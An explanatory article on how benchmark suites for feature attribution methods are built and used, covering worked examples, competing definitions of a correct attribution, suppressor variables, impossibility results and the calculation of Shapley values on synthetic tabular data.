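# Open-source benchmark suites for feature attribution: how to build, check, release and use them

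## What feature attribution is and what a benchmark suite contains

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features can be columns of a table, pixels of an image or words of a text. An attribution method produces these scores, and the methods a newcomer will meet first are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) write an attribution method as a function $g$ that takes a model $f$ and a data point $x$ with $D$ features and returns $D$ scores, $g(x, f) = w$. A benchmark suite is a released package of data, models, reference answers, metrics and code for comparing attribution methods.

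Suppose a bank's model takes a loan application and returns a probability of default, the bank turns the applicant down, and the applicant wants to know why. An attribution method might return scores of +0.30 for a past bankruptcy, +0.15 for a low salary and −0.05 for ten years with the same employer, meaning that the bankruptcy raised the estimated risk the most and the steady job lowered it a little. Under most methods, the scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a reference input, for example 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The reference input, which papers often call the baseline, supplies the values that stand for absent features, such as zero, the mean or a blurred patch of an image.

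### How the main families work

A much simpler lending example makes the methods easier to distinguish. The model returns 1 (refuse) when an applicant has both a low income and an earlier default, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is 1 when the problem is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The same formula applies to feature values between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this function as its running example, without the lending context. In this example, the applicant has both problems, so the output is 1.

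The simplest method scores each feature by its gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. One backward pass through a network yields all the scores, but an important feature can score near zero where the output has levelled off. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Both methods give our applicant 1 for income and 1 for the default, so the scores sum to 2 even though the output is only 1. Gradient × Input scores add up correctly only for linear models, and a feature whose value is zero always scores zero, even when that value is informative.

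Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. The scores sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at the two inputs. If the reference is an applicant with neither low income nor a default (0, 0), income and default get ½ each. If it is an applicant with the same low income but no default (1, 0), the default gets the whole difference and income gets 0.

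DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference. It measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two and passes those differences back through the network, layer by layer, to the input features. Its attributions are designed to add up to the same total as those from Integrated Gradients, but it uses a single forward and backward pass, while Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300 steps.

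Class activation maps are used with image models. Grad-CAM, the usual version, starts with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that mark where the network has detected some pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps to produce a soft heat map over regions of the image. Variants such as Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ calculate the weights differently.

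LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on the weighting. If all four combinations of our two features count equally, income and default get ½ each, but if the weight halves with each feature changed, they get ⅔ each.

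Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

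The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For the small lender, with (0, 0) as the reference, income changes nothing when it comes first and takes the output from 0 to 1 when it comes second, so its value is ½. Exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey regard as generally infeasible above 20 features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a group of methods that avoid this exhaustive calculation. KernelSHAP estimates the values by a weighted regression on a sample of feature subsets, and TreeSHAP calculates them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees. All of these methods still require choosing what "absent" means, because $v$ depends on it.

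### The disagreement problem

One refusal now has four explanations, all calculated correctly: (1, 1), (½, ½), (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions of Integrated Gradients are each valid relative to their own reference input. Blaming the default alone, (0, 1), is correct if the applicant is compared with a low-income applicant who never defaulted, and an even split, (½, ½), is correct if the comparison is with someone who has neither problem.

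With real models the differences are larger and harder to trace. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any of them minded differences in the raw numbers, since 24 of the 25 thought these weren't comparable across methods. They cared about differences in the top features, their order and their signs.

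Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on those terms for six methods and four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a loan data set with twenty features. It also depended on what counted as a feature. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

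Different choices of reference do not explain all of this, because some methods fail outright. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random values. The heat maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network, looked much the same afterward, so they can hardly be evidence about the model. Agreement between methods does not show that they are right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement through a training parameter, and a model can presumably reach high agreement that way whether or not the agreed scores are accurate.

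An attribution could be checked by comparing it with the correct one, but nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained model. The developers know the weights and can run the model on any input, but they do not know which features it relies on, which is why they want an attribution. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) names this lack of ground truth as one of the two main obstacles to evaluating attribution methods. The other is how much explanations vary from model to model.

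### The parts of a suite

Builders of suites get around this obstacle by constructing cases where they know the correct attributions, either because they chose which features determine the label or because they know what the model computes. A full suite contains data, models, ground-truth attributions, metrics, method implementations, a random control and stored results, but few published suites have all seven.

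Without shared data, every paper tests on examples of its own choosing and the findings do not accumulate. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 earlier evaluation studies and found that they had reached contradictory conclusions about methods such as Grad-CAM, depending on the set-up. Synthetic data also allow exact calculations that real data do not. Liu and colleagues, who built XAI-Bench, draw features from distributions they specify, so they can calculate exactly what a model would output on average when only some of the features are known. On real data, one can only approximate this average, sometimes very badly.

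Everyone who uses a suite also needs to test on the same models. Two groups that train their own networks on the same data may get networks that rely on different features, so the same attribution scores can be right for one network and wrong for the other. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) therefore supplies sixteen pre-trained models. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its tabular data sets with a model whose weights were set by hand so that its behaviour is known exactly.

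Ground-truth attributions are the reference answers, and they vary in how much they specify. Some suites give a score for every feature, others only a mask that marks the relevant pixels or words. Yang and Kim's suite, BAM, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), specifies less than either. They pasted objects onto photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the objects and another to name the scenes. They claim only that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, which they confirmed by removing the objects and measuring each network's accuracy. A suite with no reference answers can still rank methods on indirect measures, but it cannot establish that any of the attribution scores are right. Klein and colleagues accept that limit in their suite, LATEC, and use twenty metrics instead.

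A metric turns the comparison into a number, which depends on the metric's code as well as the idea behind it. Many metrics alter the input and measure the change in output, but Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks differ in how they alter it, by how much and in what units (such as pixels or patches). Barr et al. (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared metrics of how well attribution scores reflect what the model does, known as faithfulness, and found that these metrics also disagree. If a suite publishes data and answers but no metric code, two users can start from identical attributions and report different methods as best.

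The same goes for the methods. LIME's results depend on its sampling and weighting, and Integrated Gradients' results depend on its reference input. Without a common implementation, a bad result for LIME may be due to the particular version tested. Lee and colleagues, for example, found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library while testing their suite.

A random control is a set of randomly drawn attribution scores, evaluated with the same metrics as the methods being tested. It takes almost no effort to include, and some results are hard to interpret without it. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments from 2021, SHAP scored 0.537 on a metric called monotonicity, which runs from 0 to 1, but random scores got 0.525 and the best method only 0.562, so the metric barely separated the methods from noise. The correlation with true Shapley values did separate them, with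 0.004 for random scores and 0.810 for SHAP. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, add two edge-detection filters and the input image itself as further controls, all of which ignore the model. This seems wise for images, where a map that traces outlines can look convincing even if it reflects nothing about the model.

The stored results in a benchmark suite let others check a comparison without running all of it again. Klein and colleagues, for example, released 326,790 heat maps and 378,000 metric scores along with their code. Anyone with a new metric can apply it to the existing maps, and anyone who doubts a ranking can recompute it from the scores.

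### Method libraries, evaluation toolkits and suites

Papers tend to list three related kinds of software together: method libraries, evaluation toolkits and benchmark suites. Captum is a method library for the PyTorch framework. It implements attribution methods but is not intended to evaluate them. Quantus is an evaluation toolkit, which calculates metrics on data and models that the user supplies. Lee and colleagues credit it with over 30 metrics and no pre-loaded data sets. A benchmark suite, unlike an evaluation toolkit, supplies the test cases.

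For the bank, Captum would score the entries on the refused applicant's form, and Quantus would measure, for example, whether altering the top-scored entries changes the model's output. Neither tool can supply the correct attribution for the bank's model, and nor can a benchmark suite, but a suite can show how the same methods performed on models where the correct attribution is known.

In practice, benchmark suites and method libraries overlap. Agarwal and colleagues built their method implementations partly on Captum, and M4 is part of InterpretDL, a method library. *EXACT* (2024) describes a prototype platform that brings several suites together, starting with XAI-TRIS. The platform compares new methods against earlier results for up to sixteen methods from Captum and another library, iNNvestigate.

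Published comparisons of suites do not always match the suites' own papers. For instance, Lee and colleagues list OpenXAI as having no ground truth, but Agarwal and colleagues provide ground-truth masks for its synthetic data, with a theorem that any accurate model trained on those data will follow the masks. Lee and colleagues object that real training produces imperfect models, which the theorem does not cover. The comparison of the main open suites below is based on the original papers.

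| Suite | Year | Data | Source of ground truth | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, Yang and Kim | 2019 | Images | Relative importance only, between pairs of models or inputs | 100,000 images, trained models, three metrics |
| XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues | 2021 | Tabular, synthetic | Shapley values calculated from known feature distributions | Data generators, five metrics, random control, raw results |
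| OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues | 2022 | Tabular, seven real sets and one synthetic | Feature masks for the synthetic set; none for the real sets | Data loaders, 16 pre-trained models, six methods, metrics, random control, leaderboards |
| M4, Li and colleagues | 2023 | Images and text | Varies by metric: none, consensus of several models, or planted image patches | Method and metric code in InterpretDL, run on public data and models |
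| XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues | 2023 (preprint) | Images, synthetic | Position of planted shapes | 12 data sets, three metrics, four controls that ignore the model |
| LATEC, Klein and colleagues | 2024 | Images, 3D volumes, point clouds | None | Code for 17 methods and 20 metrics, stored heat maps and scores |
| XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues | 2025 | Tabular, images and text, synthetic | Full scores for six data generators, masks for four, none for two | Data generators, handcrafted and trained models, metrics |

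## Deciding what counts as a correct attribution

The builders of a suite have to define a correct attribution before they can supply reference answers. Their definition can determine which method scores best, even on a model small enough to work out by hand.

### One model, three correct rankings

Suppose a model computes $f = 4a + 2b + c$ from three independent features with means of 1, 1 and 0. It outputs 15 for the input $(1, 3, 5)$ and 6 for the average input.

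The gradient consists of the coefficients, (4, 2, 1), which are the changes in output for a one-unit change in each feature. It ranks $a$ first. Gradient × Input gives (4, 6, 5), the amount each feature adds compared with an input of zeros, and ranks $b$ first. When the features are independent, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value minus its mean. This gives (0, 4, 5), which sums to the 9 points by which this output exceeds the average output. SHAP ranks $c$ first and gives $a$ a score of 0 because the value of $a$ in this input equals its mean.

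These lists are all correct, but they rank the features in three different orders. The table shows how the lists score when a suite uses one of them as its reference answer. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| Reference answer | Gradient | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients (4, 2, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Contributions relative to zero (4, 6, 5) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
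| Contributions relative to the mean (0, 4, 5) | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients can produce any of the three columns. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the method gives (4, 6, 5) with zeros as the reference input and (0, 4, 5) with the means. Some implementations let the user skip the final multiplication by the change in each feature, which leaves (4, 2, 1). The method therefore scores −0.5, −1 or 1 against the coefficients, depending on its settings.

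Coefficients are also weak reference answers because they depend on units. If someone records $c$ in units ten times as large, its value falls to 0.5 and its coefficient rises to 10. The gradient now ranks $c$ first instead of last, although the model's predictions are unchanged and the contribution of $c$ is still 5. A suite has to fix the scale of every feature if it uses coefficients, or the reference input if it uses contributions.

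### The same effect in OpenXAI's results

A published leaderboard can turn on this choice. Agarwal and colleagues tested their six methods on HELOC, a data set of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines with 23 features each, where the task is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years. For a logistic regression model, they reported these average rank correlations with the reference answer over 1,000 test cases:

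| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 |
| SHAP | 0.291 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 |
| Random control | 0.002 |

The appendix to the OpenXAI paper defines the reference answer as the coefficients of the logistic regression, which are in the first row of the table for the three-feature model. SHAP does only somewhat better than noise when scored against those coefficients, but it may not be a poor method, because the score depends on that choice of reference.

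A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve. Its gradient at any input is the list of coefficients multiplied by a single positive number, the slope of the curve at that point. The gradient therefore always ranks the features as the coefficients do, so its score of 1.000 was guaranteed. SmoothGrad averages these gradients, so the same applies. LIME's local linear model approximately estimates the gradient, and its score of 0.946 probably reflects mostly sampling error.

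Integrated Gradients got a different result because Agarwal and colleagues ran it with the final multiplication turned off, as the appendix shows. With the multiplication on and zeros as the reference input, it would have ranked the features the same way as Gradient × Input, for the same algebraic reason, and scored 0.291. SHAP presumably gets the same score because it also multiplies coefficients by feature values. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled all features to a common range, which removes differences in units, but a slope still doesn't measure how much a feature contributed to a prediction.

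The second metric in their paper adds a little random noise to the features that a method scored highest and records how far the predicted probability moves. Gradients and LIME got 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and the random control 0.039. These scores agree with the ranking but don't confirm it independently, because this metric also measures slopes. When every feature receives noise of the same size, the output moves most for the features with the largest coefficients.

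Agarwal and colleagues describe these findings as illustrative, and also as an example of how OpenXAI can reveal the limitations of existing methods. The second description is fair only for users who care about slopes. An applicant who wants to know which small change would move the estimate most needs the slope, so SHAP is the wrong tool for that purpose. But a bank that wants to know what set this applicant apart from the average one learns almost nothing about SHAP from a score of 0.291. SHAP did far better in XAI-Bench, where the reference answers are Shapley values, though the data were different.

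### Data ground truth and model ground truth

Slopes and contributions both describe the model. Builders of suites disagree more sharply about whether the reference answer should describe the model at all. The reference answer can be a data ground truth, which is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data, or a model ground truth, which is the set of features the model under test uses, rightly or wrongly.

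The clearest case of a model using a feature unrelated to the label is a suppressor variable, which the model uses to cancel noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) gives a minimal example. The label $s$ is either −1 or 1. Feature $a$ is the label plus some noise, $a = s + n$, and feature $b$ is only the noise, $b = n$. Feature $b$ alone predicts the label no better than guessing, and $a$ alone gives a noisy estimate. The best model is $a - b$, which equals $s$ exactly.

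*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will compare each patient's reading with what is normal for their age. Age improves the prediction even though old and young people are equally likely to have the disease.

In the small example, if the label is 1 and the noise is 3, then $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and the model returns 1. Gradient × Input gives (4, −3), and so does SHAP with independent features if the noise averages zero. The score of −3 for $b$ is a large error under a data ground truth, where the right score is 0, but it is valid under a model ground truth.

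Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version in which the noise in $a$ and the noise in $b$ are only partly correlated. If the correlation is $c$ and the standard deviations of the noise are $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the weights of the best model satisfy

$$\frac{w_b}{w_a} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}.$$

In one illustration, the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, and the useless feature gets a slightly larger weight than the useful one. In other cases its weight is more than twice as large. Keeping only the top-scored features therefore does not reliably remove suppressors.

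Gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients credit $b$ whenever the noise is correlated. Shapley values do too, whether the calculation treats the features as independent or uses their true joint distribution. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already reported that, in simulations, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes a score back through a network) and several other methods failed to reject suppressors.

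A few methods do give $b$ a score of exactly zero. One is Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the small example, the output is $s$. If the two labels are equally common, $s$ has a covariance of 1 with $a$ and 0 with $b$, so Pattern returns (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, whereas a gradient depends only on the model.

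### Is crediting a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method may give a feature a non-zero score only if that feature is statistically associated with the label, a requirement called the statistical association property. By this standard, crediting $b$ is a false positive.

Their main argument is about how people use attributions. A doctor who sees that a model gave weight to age might reject a sound model or come to believe that age carries information about the disease. A researcher looking for new risk factors would be led to a variable that isn't one. Someone choosing a treatment might try to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In hiring, a high score for a protected attribute such as sex could mean that the model exploits it or that the model is removing its influence from other features.

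They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning. When the noise in the small example rises by 1, both $a$ and $b$ rise by 1 and the output does not change. The output is statistically independent of $b$, so it seems odd to claim that the model bases its decision on $b$.

Finally, they warn that the usual tests of faithfulness cannot detect the problem. Many of these tests remove a feature and measure how much worse the model performs. If the noise has a variance of 9, setting $b$ to zero raises the expected squared error from 0 to 9, and setting $a$ to zero raises it to 10. By this measure, the useless feature is almost as important as the useful one, so a method that credits the useless feature looks faithful.

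The opposing argument starts from the model's formula, $a - b$. Changing $b$ while holding $a$ fixed changes the output by the same amount. Agarwal and colleagues hold that an attribution should describe the model's behaviour rather than the data's. They imagine a label that depends on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could rely on C and D instead and still be very accurate. An attribution that correctly identified C and D would then fail a test based on how the data were generated.

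Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also want an attribution to describe the model faithfully, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. They define a component's reference score as the model's output minus its output when that component is removed. In the small example, with zero as the removed value, the scores are $1 - (-3) = 4$ for $a$ and $1 - 4 = -3$ for $b$, so by this definition a method that returns 0 for the suppressor is wrong.

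The argument from independence seems the weakest part of the case against crediting $b$, because it holds only while $a$ and $b$ vary together. If the instrument that records $b$ fails and returns zero, the output in the example jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer checking what the model depends on needs to know this in advance, and an attribution of zero would hide it. A hospital needs the same information before it uses the blood-pressure model on a population where pressure changes differently with age.

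The argument about misuse is much stronger. People read "important" as "related to the outcome", and that inference fails for a suppressor. But this is a reason to be clear about which question the scores answer, and Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different notions of correctness. A developer in one of their examples wants to delete unused inputs, so needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors. Their regulator, who is checking a hiring model for bias, really needs two answers that no single list of scores supplies: whether the model uses the protected attribute, and whether that attribute is associated with job performance in the data.

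### What a data ground truth leaves open

A suite that adopts the data definition must still decide how much credit to give each feature that is related to the label. The statistical association property only rules out credit for unrelated features, so on its own it supports a mask and not a full set of scores. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the label, and that if $b$ contains even a trace of $s$, its correct score is unclear.

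Interactions between features cause more trouble. Suppose that two features are independent coin flips and the label is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. The property's formal definition considers each feature separately, so both should score zero, which no one would want. That result also fits poorly with the property's stated purposes, which Haufe and colleagues say include discovering complex genetic interactions. A suite with interacting features would need to define association for groups of features or treat the planted features as the correct answer.

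The definition also affects which new methods look like progress. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced PatternLocal, which converts the weights of a local linear model such as LIME's, much as Pattern does, to reduce the influence of suppressors. They report that in an extensive search over settings it consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS, where Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is associated with the label. Haufe is a co-author of both the suite and the method. It is legitimate to test a method against the goal it was designed for, and the result is good evidence that PatternLocal reduces this kind of false positive, but not that it describes models better than LIME does. On a suite like OpenXAI, which treats the model's coefficients as the correct attribution,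 the same conversion would probably lower the score wherever features are correlated.

### The impossibility results

Each definition so far has at least produced an answer. Several theorems limit benchmark suites less than their titles suggest, although they seem to show that finding a correct attribution is hopeless in general.

The best-known results are the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues (2024). Sarpong and Commey summarise them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises them more loosely, saying that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That can't be literally true, because Shapley values have both properties. Completeness here means that the scores sum to the difference between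 two outputs, and linearity means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

An attribution can be judged correct or incorrect once a suite's designers have stated the question it should answer. For the three-feature model, if the question is how much each feature contributes relative to the mean, then (0, 4, 5) is correct and (4, 2, 1) is not, whichever axioms one prefers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because this amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. Their conclusion holds for a heat map presented without a stated question.

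The result in Caraker and colleagues, a preprint by three independent researchers, concerns correlated features. It claims that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The definitions matter a great deal:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model's attribution scores do. The scores here are global ones, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a whole data set.
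- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The theorem also assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. For example, if features $a$ and $b$ are nearly identical, one training run might give $3a + b$ and another $a + 3b$. Both models return about $4a$, so their predictions barely differ, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The full proof is that a complete ranking must put one feature first, say $a$, and a stable ranking must keep $a$ first for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to the second model.

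Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and there is little reason to doubt it. It follows almost directly from its assumption, since if two models rank the features differently, no fixed order can match both. How often retraining reverses a ranking matters more in practice. They report instability in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed, and derive a reversal rate of one half for a pair of interchangeable features. The assumption fails when features are uncorrelated, when training always yields the same model, or when the training algorithm has a built-in bias toward one feature over another.

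The theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed model. It also does not help to choose between attribution methods, because "faithful" means only that the ranking agrees with the scores already chosen. If two models return the same predictions, the theorem cannot be used to decide whether SHAP or the gradient explains either model better.

When features are correlated, separately trained models can rely on different ones. If a suite publishes such data with one correct ranking and lets each user train a model, an attribution method that describes every model correctly will lose points on some of them. The ranking may still be true of the data, for example if the builders calculated the label from $a$ and added $b$ as a near copy, but it won't be faithful to every model trained on that data. Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection with their features A to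 D.

A suite can deal with this problem in several ways. It can release trained models with fixed weights and give a separate answer for each, or it can calculate the answer afresh for every model a user trains. It can draw its features independently, as OpenXAI's synthetic generator does, although this makes the data less realistic. If a suite uses one answer for all models, it can also allow ties, so that $a$ and $b$ share a rank and a method isn't penalized for ranking either one higher. Caraker and colleagues recommend a similar approach for practitioners, averaging the size of the SHAP values over many retrained models. This gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores, and they report that using 25 or more models brings the rate of reversals below 1%. However, a suite shouldn't use this average as the reference answer for any single model, because it describes what models trained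 on these data tend to use.

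## Building tabular data whose attributions can be calculated

If a suite defines a correct attribution as each feature's contribution to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, builders usually divide that difference using Shapley values. To calculate these exactly, they must know the model's average output when only some features are known, for every subset of features. Real tables almost never have enough rows for this, so builders generate their own.

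### Why real tables fall short

HELOC, the home-equity dataset in OpenXAI, has 9,871 rows and 23 features. For a subset of six features, one applicant's Shapley calculation requires the model's average output over everyone who shares the applicant's values on those six features, and the table may contain nobody else who does. The full calculation requires one such average for each of the $2^{23}$ subsets, about 8.4 million in all.

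The builder can estimate the averages by fitting a distribution to the table or by using similar rows instead of identical ones. But there are so many subsets that some estimates will probably rely on little data. The reference answer will then contain the estimator's errors, and an attribution method that makes the same errors will look more accurate than it is.

### How XAI-Bench calculates its answers

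XAI-Bench, the suite by Liu and colleagues, avoids this by drawing its data from a known distribution. The main experiments use a multivariate Gaussian, in which every feature has a bell-shaped distribution and a covariance matrix specifies how the features vary together. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation, $\rho$, which the user can set.

The Gaussian is convenient because the absent features, given the known ones, also follow a Gaussian, and its parameters have a formula. Call the absent features group 1 and the known features group 2, and split the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to match. If the known features have the values $x_2$, the absent ones have mean and covariance

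$$\mu^* = \mu_1 + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(x_2 - \mu_2), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{11} - \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

If two features have a correlation of 0.5, learning that one equals 1 moves the expected value of the other from 0 to 0.5 and cuts its variance from 1 to 0.75.

The XAI-Bench paper prints a plus sign in the second formula, which would raise the variance to 1.25. This must be a mistake, because knowing one Gaussian feature can't make a correlated one harder to predict. The error wouldn't affect the average output of a linear model, which depends only on the mean. But for a model that squares the absent feature, the correct average output is $0.5^2 + 0.75 = 1$, and the printed formula gives 1.5. Anyone who rebuilds the generator should use the minus sign and check any borrowed code for the same error.

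Next come the labels. XAI-Bench computes a raw label from the features and rescales it to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a model which always predicts the mean has a squared error of 1 on every data set. With five features, the four kinds of label are:

- **Linear:** $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$.
- **Piecewise constant:** a sum of three step functions, one for each of the first three features.
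- **Nonlinear additive:** $\sin(x_1) + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$.
- **Piecewise linear:** a weighted sum whose weights rise from 0 to 4 across the features when the feature values add up to a positive number, and fall from 4 to 0 otherwise.

Only the piecewise linear labels contain interactions between features. In the other three, a feature's effect on the label never depends on the other features, which makes them easier than most real problems. The fifth feature has no effect on the label in any of those three.

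The user then trains a model on 1,000 rows. Liu and colleagues used linear regression, a decision tree and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network). For each test row, the calculation covers all 32 subsets of the five features. The features in a subset keep their values, the formula above supplies random draws of the others, and the model's average output over those draws is the $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same approach and notes that more draws can make the result as precise as one likes. The attributions describe the trained model, not the label formula, so they remain valid even if the model has learned the labels badly.

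XAI-Bench can also draw features from a mixture of Gaussians or from a multinomial distribution, which produces counts that add up to a fixed total. Both have conditional distributions with known formulas, so the rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Observational and interventional Shapley values

Suppose a model uses only one of two features, $f = a$, and ignores $b$. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the input is $(1, 1)$. There are two common ways to fill in an absent feature. An observational Shapley value, also called a conditional one, draws it from its distribution given the known features. An interventional value, also called a marginal one, ignores the known features and draws it from its overall distribution. The average outputs are:

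| Known features | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

In the observational column, $a$ adds 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, which averages to 0.75. Feature $b$ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25. So $b$ gets a quarter of the credit even though the model does not use it. The interventional values are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

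The observational values measure how much learning a feature's value changes the output one should expect from the model. Someone who knows only that $b = 1$ should expect 0.5 instead of 0. The interventional values measure how much setting the feature changes the output, and setting $b$ changes nothing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the interventional version true to the model and the observational version true to the data, and argue that the choice between them should depend on the application. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in absent features.

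Observational values explain the output of a particular model and depend on the data only through the correlations between features, so they are still not a data ground truth in the sense of the previous section.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect with American health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. The interventional values assigned no credit to body mass index, while the observational values assigned it some and reduced the credit of the other features, because it is correlated with them. Observational values can help, for example, an auditor who suspects that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through other features after its developers removed it. However, these values also depend on which unused features the auditor includes.

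Their loan experiment favours the interventional version. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and set the features to their means one at a time in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, but I think this is a weak test.

For the log odds, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Setting the feature to its mean removes exactly this amount from the log odds, so a ranking by these values was bound to do well.

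Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values spread credit across the group and found more of the 40 genes that determined the response than interventional values did. But interventional values worked about as well when the researchers switched to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours.

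The main objection to interventional values is that they test the model on impossible inputs. If waist size and body mass index vary independently, some of the invented patients will have a very large waist and a very low body mass index. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. Observational values avoid this problem, but they credit features that the model ignores. The two versions are equal when features are independent.

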